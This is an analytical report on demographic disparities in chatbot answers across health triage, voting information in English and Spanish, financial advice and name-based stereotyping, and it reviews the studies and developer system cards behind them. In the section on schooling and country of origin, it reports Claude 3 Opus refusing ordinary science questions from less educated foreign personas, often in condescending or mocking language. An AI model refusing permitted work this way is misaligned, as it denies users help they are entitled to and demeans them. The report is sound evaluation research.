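| Factor | Clear cases: advice not urgent enough | Borderline cases: advice shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Black / race not stated | 17.0% / 14.3% | 7.1% / 9.6% |
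| Woman / man | 17.0% / 14.3% | 9.2% / 7.5% |
| Barrier to care / none | 14.3% / 17.0% | 9.6% / 7.1% |
| Symptoms played down / not | 13.4% / 17.9% | 13.3% / 3.3% |

Only the last result for borderline cases was statistically significant. Even there, 30 of the 32 shifted answers stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable.

The null results for race, sex and barriers to care do not show equal treatment. For race, the rate of advice that was not urgent enough could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher. With 112 responses for each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a rise of about 15 points or more. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw a firm conclusion, but they also write that the system showed "resistance to sociodemographic biases", a stronger claim than the data support.

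When the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis and supplied laboratory results, the advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 8 responses for Black patients and 1 of 8 for white patients. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 28 per cent of the time in a single comparison, and the chance of finding one somewhere among many possible comparisons is higher. The result deserves a larger test.

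The prompts also limit what the race comparison can show, because the prompts mentioned race only for Black patients, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. White users may well leave out their race, but the test can't separate the effect of being Black from the effect of mentioning race at all. One of the journal's reviewers also pointed out that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations make little difference.

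A clearer failure was unrelated to demographic traits. In one case of suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that added normal test results. Only four of 14 versions of such cases ever triggered the banner.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and gave a misleading picture of real performance. In a fuller reply reported by Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and only a limited number of users had access at that point. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients give less complete information, so the system is unlikely to do better with them. The journal had asked for data on actual use, but the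 researchers had none, so neither side's argument is based on a test under real conditions.

### How the form of the answer changes the result

The study's prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one letter, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions matter. They gave the study's 60 basic cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four formats. A physician checked that the versions written in patients' language kept the same facts and urgency.

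| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Advice within the accepted range, all cases | Advice not urgent enough, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's language | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models' apparent failure rate in emergencies rose when they could answer in their own words, although OpenAI's objection might suggest that it would fall. But graders had to reduce each answer to one letter. Every free-text answer that counted as a failure told the patient to see a doctor within 48 hours, and many also said to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high.

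About 60 per cent of all free-text answers made urgent care depend on information the model had not been given, and 37 per cent asked the patient a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore regard each answer as the first turn of a conversation that the test cuts short. They recommend scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that the model gets answers to its questions before anyone grades its advice.

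The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma cases required the emergency department. If that physician is right, much of the 52 per cent failure rate reflects a disagreement among doctors. But the replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so its results do not clear that product. The six models gave a new answer in each format, so part of the difference between formats may come from changes in the advice itself. The four-format comparison used only one version of each patient, so it provides no evidence about disparities by race or sex.

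Later models may also do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Between the patient and the chatbot

A model that does well when given a complete case description may still fail to help the person using it. Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier British study, with a different design, in which general-purpose chatbots gave users the wrong triage advice more often than not. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which real users reported too few symptoms and misapplied even correct advice.

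Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice in 90 per cent of cases when it has all the relevant facts. If 80 per cent of users supply those facts and 80 per cent of those who receive the right advice apply it correctly, the chatbot succeeds with 58 per cent of users (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8). In a group where both shares are 65 per cent, it succeeds with 38 per cent. The model is equally accurate for both groups when it has the facts, but their success rates differ by 20 percentage points. This calculation ignores users who get the right advice despite leaving something out.

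An auditor who gives the model complete cases will miss both losses. Letting patients describe the problem themselves will capture the first. To measure the second, the auditor also has to ask users what they would do next, because grading only the chatbot's answers misses it.

A chatbot can recover some of the missing facts by asking for them. A clinician who hears that someone has used an inhaler four times will ask whether it helped. Longer conversations should therefore improve health advice, if the model uses the answers well.

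### When a request is spread over many turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving task. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when a simulated user revealed the details over several messages than when the model received the complete request at once. The models lost some of their ability, but mostly they became less reliable. When they went wrong, they did not recover.

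An early mistake can persist because a chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation, including its own replies, with each new message. Suppose a patient first writes that their chest feels tight and they are worried about work, and the chatbot suggests stress. When the patient later mentions pain in the left arm, the chatbot may treat it as another sign of stress. If the patient had given all three facts at the start of a new chat, the chatbot might have warned of a possible heart problem.

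Small differences between groups can grow in the same way. If a chatbot misreads 2 per cent of one group's messages and 5 per cent of another's, a test of single messages will show a gap of three points. If the chatbot never recovers from a misreading, then after ten messages it will have gone wrong in 18 per cent of the first group's conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 40 per cent of the second's (1 − 0.95¹⁰), a gap of 22 points. If it always corrected itself by the next message, the gap would stay at about three points.

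Researchers disagree about the cause of the loss. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to models misreading what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability. They report that a method based on this explanation greatly reduced the loss. If they are right, the loss may be larger for groups whose phrasing is harder for a model to interpret, but the average results can't confirm this.

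Training can close most of the gap between how models perform when they get a request all at once and when they get it in pieces, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) show the same model a task both ways and train it to respond to the pieces as it does to the whole. The trained models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their performance on complete requests. Chen and colleagues write that even the most advanced models still have the gap.

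Few of these results concern health, and there is little direct evidence on differences between groups. Gourabathina and colleagues compared men and women in simulated medical conversations, but they used old models and text they had altered. *Lost in Simulation* also found that its agent did worse with AAVE speakers, but it did not test the agent with the same facts in a single message, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from the conversation.

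Stored memory could carry a misreading into later chats. A chatbot that wrongly recorded a patient as anxious might be slower to take new symptoms seriously months later. Memory could also help, for example by reminding the chatbot of a drug allergy. OpenAI's system card describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, and reports gains on tests in which no single message reveals the risk of self-harm or violence. Ramaswamy and colleagues started a new conversation for every variant to prevent carry-over, so their study did not test the effects of memory.

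### How to test long use by group

To find out whether long conversations harm some groups more than others, researchers could recruit patients who differ in first language, schooling and age, and have them describe real health problems in their own words. Clinicians would establish the relevant facts and the right level of urgency for each case. The researchers would then present the same case to the chatbot in three ways:

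1. All the patient's information in one message.
2. The same information over several messages, with answers to likely questions scripted in advance.
3. A free conversation between the patient and the chatbot.

The difference between the first two would measure how much worse the model does when information arrives in pieces. The free conversation would also capture the effect of what patients leave out or misunderstand. The researchers would use the public app, record the version, and ask patients at the end what they intended to do. To test memory, they could repeat some cases on accounts with identical earlier chats, with memory on for half of them and off for the rest.

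The key result would be the difference between the groups' losses, which takes more data to measure than an ordinary gap. Suppose one group's share of correct advice falls from 85 to 75 per cent when the information is spread over several messages, and another's falls from 85 to 65. The second group has lost ten points more. With the same 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power used earlier, the number of conversations needed is:

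n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875 + 0.1275 + 0.2275) / 0.10² ≈ 526

The four numbers in brackets are the variances for the two groups in the two formats. The study would need about 526 conversations for each group in each format, or roughly 2,100 in total. Each conversation counts once because its turns are not independent. To detect an extra loss of five points, the study would need about 8,200. Using the same cases in both formats would reduce these numbers, and comparing more groups would increase them.

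## Election and money advice by language, schooling and income

Voting rules are the same whatever language a citizen asks in, so a worse answer in Spanish is clearly a disparity. Money advice is harder to audit because good advice depends on a person's circumstances, so two groups may get different answers for legitimate reasons.

### Voting questions in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026, the researchers asked six chatbot models questions about US elections. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and asked every model each question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of each state's 20 questions were practical, such as whether someone else can return a voter's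 ballot. The other five were leading questions based on false or disputed claims, for example about voting by noncitizens.

For the practical questions, the researchers compiled reference answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible faults in each chatbot's answer, and seven analysts then graded the answers by hand.

| Grade | Meaning | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Current, correct and sufficient for the question | 71% | 55% |
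| Incomplete or unclear | Correct at its core, but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | Based on old rules or dates, or contradicted by the reference answer | 12% | 18% |

The share of accurate and complete answers was 16 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English, a relative fall of 23 per cent. Given the definition of "incomplete", up to 29 per cent of English answers and 45 per cent of Spanish ones could have led someone to lose their vote. For English, De la Fuente and colleagues count only the 12 per cent of answers that were outdated or inaccurate, and say that some of the omitted details would have been useful but not essential.

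Wrong dates are the clearest danger. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. Five of the six models gave an outdated deadline of five business days after the election (10 November) for Arizona voters to fix a mail-ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. A temporary law allows only five calendar days (8 November). Some answers also suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states, or gave wrong instructions about where Ohio voters who had moved should vote.

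Other errors made voting look harder than it is. Models often said that a witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered voter in the state or a notary, although any adult US citizen has qualified since 2024. A voter who followed that advice would still cast a valid ballot, but one who couldn't find such a witness might give up.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish (points) |
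|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | more than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than 20 |

The overall gap is too large to be chance. Even if the six models' answers to a question carried no more information than a single answer, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors from zero. GPT-5.5's own gap is less certain, at 1.8 standard errors from zero before accounting for the matched questions.

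Incomplete answers account for about 64 per cent of the drop, although the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. Literal translation caused some of the problems, for instance by confusing polling places with county election offices. Models may also have searched the web less often in Spanish. Only a third of the answers without a source link were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. One in six Spanish answers to the leading questions had no link, compared with 3 per cent of the English ones. Developers could check their logs to see whether Spanish questions trigger fewer searches.

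The main result for the leading questions barely differed by language, with the models refuting the false claim in 91 per cent of English answers and 89 per cent of Spanish ones. Many of these claims have been fact-checked at length, so a model has plenty of material to draw on. A particular state's mail-ballot rules get less coverage and change more often.

The researchers tested five of the six models through an API and asked each question only once, with no memory of earlier chats. They chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than the national average. The English and Spanish prompts were also not perfectly matched. In Michigan, only the English question about voting by mail asked whether a voter must request a ballot before every election. That question called for a fuller answer in English, but one such question cannot explain a 16-point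 gap.

A language gap doesn't appear in every kind of task. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Accuracy in English ranged from 0.2 points lower to 2.5 points higher than in Persian, and the pooled difference was not significant. But exam questions don't require a model to find this year's rules, and exam scores don't show whether its advice would leave out a deadline. A developer could therefore report equal exam scores in two languages even if its model gives voters worse help in one of them.

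### Schooling and country of origin

Researchers often study schooling and income through personas, which are short descriptions of invented users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B, all now old models. They placed a persona before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,000 came from science exams and 817 tested whether a model would repeat common misconceptions.

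In their best-controlled experiment, the personas differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and similar wording. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

| Persona | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
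| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 showed no significant gap. Claude did slightly worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian, although it served the more educated Iranian almost as well as a user with no description. Llama lost accuracy with every persona, but more for the educated American than for the less educated one, so its results don't show that less schooling consistently lowers accuracy.

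Some of Claude's failures were refusals. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions asked without a persona. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. Claude declined to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, and suggested discussing fishing instead. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

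Several of the personas were caricatures. One was a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and wrote in heavy dialect, so a model could have reacted to his stated education or to his spelling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions may exaggerate the effect. *Study*, a February 2026 MIT News article about the work, reports significant drops in accuracy for all three models on both sets of questions. In the paper's main experiment, however, GPT-4's small drops on the science questions were not significant. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, but its results describe models from 2024.

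Newer evidence concerns how people write rather than what they say about themselves. *Lost in Translation* (2026) rewrote real users' requests in more and less fluent English and sent them to 34 downloadable models, which gave worse answers to the less fluent versions. A rewrite's grammatical fluency had almost no correlation with whether it kept the original intent, which suggests that the answers got worse because of the English and not because the question had changed.

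People with less schooling may also gain more from a chatbot than others. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested a language model as a voting advice tool, which recommends a party based on a person's views. It measured how much better the recommended party matched those views than the party the person had voted for. The improvement was 32 per cent larger for people with the least formal education than for those with the most.

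People whose votes matched their views poorly had more room to improve, so a larger gain doesn't mean that the advice was better. A comparison with an expert-designed model is a better test of quality. The only significant bias in that comparison was against older voters, who were slightly more likely to get a less suitable recommendation.

### Money advice for Indian personas

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 responses from GPT-4o, a model first released in 2024. The prompts described fictional Indians who made the same request for advice but differed in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence. The model also estimated each persona's income, savings and wealth before and after following the advice, so the rupee figures are guesses, not real financial data. Mahajan did this work privately, not for Amazon.

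On average, the model guessed that men started with 60.1 per cent more total resources (income, savings and wealth combined) than women. The median gap was only 8 per cent (27,000 rupees compared with 25,000). Very large guesses for some older personas raise the averages, so the median better describes how the model treated a typical pair.

After the advice, men's average resources were 123,300 rupees higher than women's, but 99,300 rupees of that gap, about 80 per cent, was already in the model's starting estimates. The remaining 24,000 rupees is closer to a measure of unequal advice, although a higher starting estimate for men also leads to a larger projected gain.

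Mahajan reports that naming the person's district cut the average gap after advice from 46.8 to 7.9 per cent, and concludes that the model relies less on gender when it knows where someone lives. Age could also explain the drop, because everyone in the district set was 25, according to the dataset's description, while the other set included people up to 70. Among 25-year-olds, the median gap after advice was 6.7 per cent without a district and 15.4 per cent with one, so this comparison doesn't support the claim that location reduced the gap.

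Caste also changed the estimates. India's official categories include Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, which cover historically disadvantaged groups, while "General" covers everyone else. Average resources after advice were 114,000 rupees lower for Scheduled Caste personas than for otherwise identical General personas, 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribe personas and 72,600 lower for Other Backward Class personas. Personas with no stated caste got about the same estimates as General ones.

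The wording of the advice differed too. In one pair, the model told a man to look for work in retail or hospitality and a woman to train in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts. In another, it recommended an emergency fund of six months' expenses to a man and three months' to a woman. A second language model classified about 96 per cent of the male and female pairs in the basic set as biased, and people who reviewed 200 cases agreed with it in 97 per cent of them.

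That rate is hard to interpret because Mahajan sent each prompt only once, so the judge may have counted random variation as bias. Random variation is less likely to explain the rupee gaps, since it should favor men and women about equally over hundreds of pairs.

### Prompts written by American adults

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues at MIT Sloan and Stanford asked about 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing. They then used GPT-5.2 to simulate what would happen to people who followed such advice every year:

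1. Pick a real prompt from someone of similar age, income and employment status to the simulated person.
2. Replace the ages and amounts in it with the simulated person's own.
3. Get advice from GPT-5.2, and have a smaller model convert it into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Apply random changes in pay, employment and investment returns, then repeat for the next year.

To compare groups, the researchers ran the simulation with prompts from only one group at a time and kept the random events the same.

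| Whose prompts | Average wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed a financial literacy question, compared with those who missed none | $46,000 lower | Less in shares |
| People who had not used AI for money advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower | Less saving |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower | Less in shares |

The differences amount to about 4 to 6 per cent of wealth, assuming people follow the advice for decades, which few will do exactly. Choukhmane and colleagues also found that the advice would move most people closer to what economists recommend, so a group can get worse advice than another and still benefit from following it. They matched prompts by income instead of comparing income groups, so these results do not show whether poorer people get worse advice.

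The study also separated the effect of what people wrote from the effect of their stated gender. The researchers added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman", chosen at random, to the 83 per cent of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. With the same label, prompts written by women led the model to recommend a share of wealth in diversified stock funds that was 0.96 percentage points lower in that year than for prompts written by men. With the same prompt, the label "woman" lowered the share by 0.54 points compared with "man". About two-thirds of the combined gap therefore came from the prompts and one-third from the label.

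Race labels had no significant effect. The estimate for "Black" compared with "white" was 0.03 points, with a margin of error running from about −0.32 to 0.38, which rules out a reduction as large as the one caused by the label "woman".

*The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) found a similar gender gap in 33 models from five companies. Changing "man" to "woman" in an otherwise identical prompt lowered the recommended share in stock funds by 1.8 points. Giving the model more information about the investor narrowed the gap but did not close it.

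There is less evidence on income itself. In *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026) asked ChatGPT about decisions such as marriage, children and education, varying the user's stated background. The advice tended to confirm the choices low-income groups already make and to prompt high-income groups to reconsider theirs. Such advice could fit a poorer person's constraints, or it could discourage a poorer student from considering university.

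### Few users announce who they are

A persona test measures how a model responds when it is given a user's trait. Amsterdam's welfare office had records of applicants' assets, but a chatbot often has only what the user has typed. If gender labels had an effect only when users stated their gender, and 17 per cent did so, the 0.54-point effect would average about 0.09 points across all users. People asking for savings advice may mention their caste even less often, although a surname can suggest it.

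Persona tests can also miss most of a gap. In the US study, two-thirds of the gender difference would have remained if the model had ignored the label, because men and women asked for different things. Men more often mentioned stocks, and women more often mentioned debt and safe investments. According to Stanford GSB, people with low financial literacy gave less information about their finances and got less personalized advice. A test that gives invented personas a standard request cannot reproduce these differences. As with dialect, a model may react differently to a stated identity than to the writing of someone from that group.

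When a model has memory, a trait the user states once can affect later answers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can store details a user asks it to remember and others that it selects itself. A person who mentioned a job loss in March might get money advice in June that takes it into account. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) describes testing this by placing advantaged and disadvantaged versions of the same user in a model's memory. An auditor could do the same for money advice, then ask a question that mentions neither version's background.

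### When a different answer is a worse one

A chatbot should change its answer when a fact about the user changes what is true or useful for them. Someone with high-interest debt usually needs different investment advice from someone without any. Shorter words can help a person who left school early, provided the answer keeps every necessary fact. Leaving a ballot deadline out of a Spanish answer is a disparity, because the deadline applies to everyone. Refusing a science question because the user comes from a village is also a disparity.

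Mahajan found that GPT-4o mentioned government schemes to 34 per cent of General personas, 71 per cent of those from Scheduled Castes and 74 per cent of those from Scheduled Tribes. This disparity is harder to judge because it could be useful if people in those groups are more likely to qualify. But the schemes counted include basic bank accounts and a pension plan that are not reserved by caste. A poor General applicant may therefore miss useful advice, and a wealthy applicant from a Scheduled Caste may hear about schemes not meant for them.

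An auditor can separate the two by varying the relevant fact and the group label independently. Suppose the fact is whether a person qualifies for a scheme, every prompt gives enough information to decide this, and the model mentions the scheme at these rates:

| | General | Scheduled Caste |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies | 80% | 82% |
| Does not qualify | 10% | 45% |

In the General column, the rate falls by 70 points when the person doesn't qualify, which is useful tailoring. In the bottom row, it rises by 35 points when only the caste changes, which is a disparity. The two-point difference in the top row may be due to chance. An equivalence test could show whether it is small enough to ignore.

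Before the test, experts should decide which facts matter and what a good answer contains for each combination of those facts. Otherwise, almost any difference between answers could be defended afterward as tailoring. Sometimes group membership is a relevant fact, as when a scholarship is open only to members of Scheduled Tribes. The auditor should then score whether each person received correct advice, because members and non-members need different answers.

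The auditor should also run the prompts without the relevant facts, since real users often omit them. Only 34 per cent of the Americans who described their finances gave a dollar amount. The gender gap in investment advice can be defended as a reasonable inference when a model has little other information, since women on average report less appetite for risk. Foltyn and Olsson's finding that more information narrows the gap fits this explanation. But many women want more risk than the average man does, and a chatbot can ask about risk instead of inferring it from gender.

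### What developers had published

Developers had published some work on users' schooling before the MIT study. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and others, many of them at Anthropic, which compared models' answers to users described as "very educated" and "very uneducated" on the questions about misconceptions. The paper tested models that were not publicly available and did not report how they performed without a description of the user.

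De la Fuente and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced partnerships with Democracy Works, a US nonprofit that provides voting information. The June tests may have come too early to capture the full benefit of these partnerships. A partnership can supply correct deadlines, but that doesn't guarantee Spanish speakers receive them. The researchers ask developers to check that answers in other languages are as complete as those in English. They also note that reporting on the reliability of election answers is voluntary.

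## What developers find when they test their own chatbots

Researchers outside a company usually have to write their own questions, invent users, or recruit people to play them. A developer already has its customers' conversations. It can also change what the product remembers about a user, test unreleased versions, and fix the faults it finds. These advantages are the best argument for first-party audits, and OpenAI used most of them in a 2024 study of users' names.

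### How OpenAI tested users' names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT answered people differently because of their first names. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness toward the person using the chatbot, rather than toward job applicants or borrowers whom a system ranks. ChatGPT could get a name from its Memory feature or from Custom Instructions, a profile that users write. At the time of the study, it had access to a name in about 15 per cent of a user's chats.

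The test had four steps.

1. Take private messages in English that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version, sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, and remove personal details.
2. Have a language model sort the messages by task, such as writing a story or creating a résumé. It sorted about 11.4 million messages, and 30 per cent of them fitted one of 66 common tasks.
3. Send the same message to the chatbot under different names. The researchers used 30 names to compare women and men, and 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and white users.
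4. Have another model, GPT-4o, compare the replies.

The researchers kept at most 20,000 messages per task, for a total of 1.1 million. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

GPT-4o looked for pairs of replies that would reinforce a harmful stereotype. In one example, a user asks for "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT takes to mean either education or engineering. An education reply to a woman and an engineering reply to a man could count as a stereotype. But a chatbot that chooses at random will sometimes produce that pair by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of the opposite pair:

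net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reverse pairs

Suppose the chatbot gives the education reply to 60 per cent of women's names and 50 per cent of men's. The stereotyped pair, in which only the woman's name gets that reply, then occurs 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of the time. The reverse pair, in which only the man's name gets it, occurs 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of the time. The net rate is 10 per cent, the same as the gap between 60 and 50. If names had no effect, the two rates would be equal and the net rate would be zero.

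The researchers did not tell GPT-4o which reply went to which group. When they tried telling it, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the group labels.

### What the study found

In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent for each of the six models tested. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six, had a rate above 2 per cent when users asked for a story. The other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task.

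The overall average hides such differences. If story requests made up 1 per cent of chats, a 2 per cent rate among them would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. OpenAI published the breakdown by task, whereas pymetrics had published only averages across jobs.

For GPT-4o mini, reverse pairs were about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones. The two kinds would have been equally common if names had no effect, so chance cannot explain most of the stereotypes the grader found.

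The rates also depended on how ChatGPT learned the name. For GPT-4o mini, they were roughly twice as high with Memory as with Custom Instructions, though the same tasks tended to have the highest rates. OpenAI's chart of the worst tasks used Custom Instructions, so it probably understates the rates for users whose names were in Memory. An outsider who could test only Custom Instructions would have identified the worst tasks but underestimated the rates for those users.

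Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards preferred responses. No outsider could have tested the unfinished versions. The finished models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. When asked "What is 44:4", an unfinished GPT-4o mini brought up infants if the user was called Melissa and chromosomes if the user was called Anthony. The finished model told both users that the answer was 11.

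The study found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies by gender or race. Because the test was so large, this null result can be more informative than those from the small health and dialect tests. With 100,000 replies per group and 90 per cent of them adequate, even an unmatched comparison would reliably detect a gap of about 0.4 percentage points. But GPT-4o graded the quality, and the main check of its grades against human raters covered stereotypes and style rather than quality.

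These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. They don't show how often OpenAI's current models stereotype their users.

### Checking the grader against people

The researchers could not show private chats to outside raters, so they generated replies to prompts from two public collections. They chose about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison and asked a diverse group of paid raters to judge them. A correlation of 1 between the model's ratings and the human average would mean the two rose and fell exactly in line with each other.

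| What the raters judged | Correlation with GPT-4o | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes about Asian users | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes about Black users | 0.67 | 74% |
| Stereotypes about Hispanic users | 0.34 | 42% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

With 50 pairs, the true correlation for gender could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.92, which is still good agreement. For Hispanic users, the range is about 0.05 to 0.57. The researchers chose gender pairs from across the whole range of ratings, which tends to raise the correlation, so agreement could be weaker on ordinary chats, where most pairs differ very little.

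The study found fewer harmful stereotypes by race than by gender in most areas. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Since the grader was less reliable on race, part of the difference could come from stereotypes it missed.

Eloundou and colleagues also tried graders from other companies and concluded that none agreed substantially better with people. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic users, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had a correlation of 0.69, twice that of GPT-4o. There were too few pairs to prove that Llama is the better judge, but the result is a good reason to use more than one grader.

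### What names cannot reveal

The experiment changed the name and kept the message the same. Like the persona tests of money advice, it therefore could not detect gaps that come from how people write or what they ask about. The researchers also removed the small share of messages and replies that revealed a gender or race, which excluded some of the chats with the most cues for a chatbot to react to.

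A name also reveals little about a user's dialect, schooling or income. The study compared two genders and four racial groups, and used only English messages from paying customers. It therefore did not measure disparities affecting the Spanish-speaking voters or less educated users in other tests. In the 85 per cent of chats where ChatGPT did not have the user's name, it could still respond to the user's spelling, grammar or stated circumstances.

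The measure counts only differences that the grader classifies as harmful stereotypes. It might miss vaguer replies to women about pensions, although the separate quality ratings could have picked these up if they happened often enough. The researchers also could not measure what users did with the answers.

Outsiders cannot repeat the study because the messages are private, but they can apply the same method to public chats. OpenAI also published the instructions needed to imitate a ChatGPT user profile through its API.

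### What system cards report about bias

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards or model cards, the reports that accompany new models. Leading AI companies promised at the White House in July 2023 that their reports would discuss "societal risks such as fairness and bias", according to Fortune (2025). A company can keep that promise without comparing how well its model serves different groups.

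"Bias" in these reports can mean several things. One common type of test checks what a model assumes about people in a story. For example, the model reads that an Asian man was caught with heroin and that a Black man was there as a drug counselor, then answers the question "Who uses drugs?" A model could answer every such question correctly and still give Black users worse advice.

Eloundou and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's 2024 system cards covered the accuracy of speech recognition across demographic groups, which does affect how well the product serves users. In October 2025 the company tested GPT-5 for political bias with 500 prompts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. The tests for teenagers in the GPT-6 Astra card do not compare them with adults. In the same card, OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish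 reliability across settings", a caution that also applies to tests for bias.

Anthropic includes "bias and integrity" in its standard safety tests. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to prompts in this area about as well as its earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran safety tests with single messages and longer conversations. It also tested the model on claude.ai, where the product's safety instructions improved some responses. Testing on claude.ai is closer to real use than testing the model alone, but the safety tests cover much more than bias.

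A comparison with an older model can't reveal a gap between groups. If both versions answer 95 per cent of one group's questions well and 80 per cent of another's, the developer can truthfully report no change.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether six models treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality. The test compares viewpoints, so it might show that a chatbot helps conservatives less than liberals, but not that it helps Spanish speakers less than English speakers. Claude graded the replies, and Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade replies to 250 prompts. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

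Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, reports scores on 18 capability benchmarks alongside those of rival models. For content safety, it reports only the change from Gemini 3.6 Flash. The text safety score, where lower is better, rose by 1.17 percentage points, and the multilingual score fell by 0.48. The card does not include the underlying rates, separate results for each language or any comparison between groups of users.

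An improvement in the multilingual average could hide a decline in one language. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for how Google ran the tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

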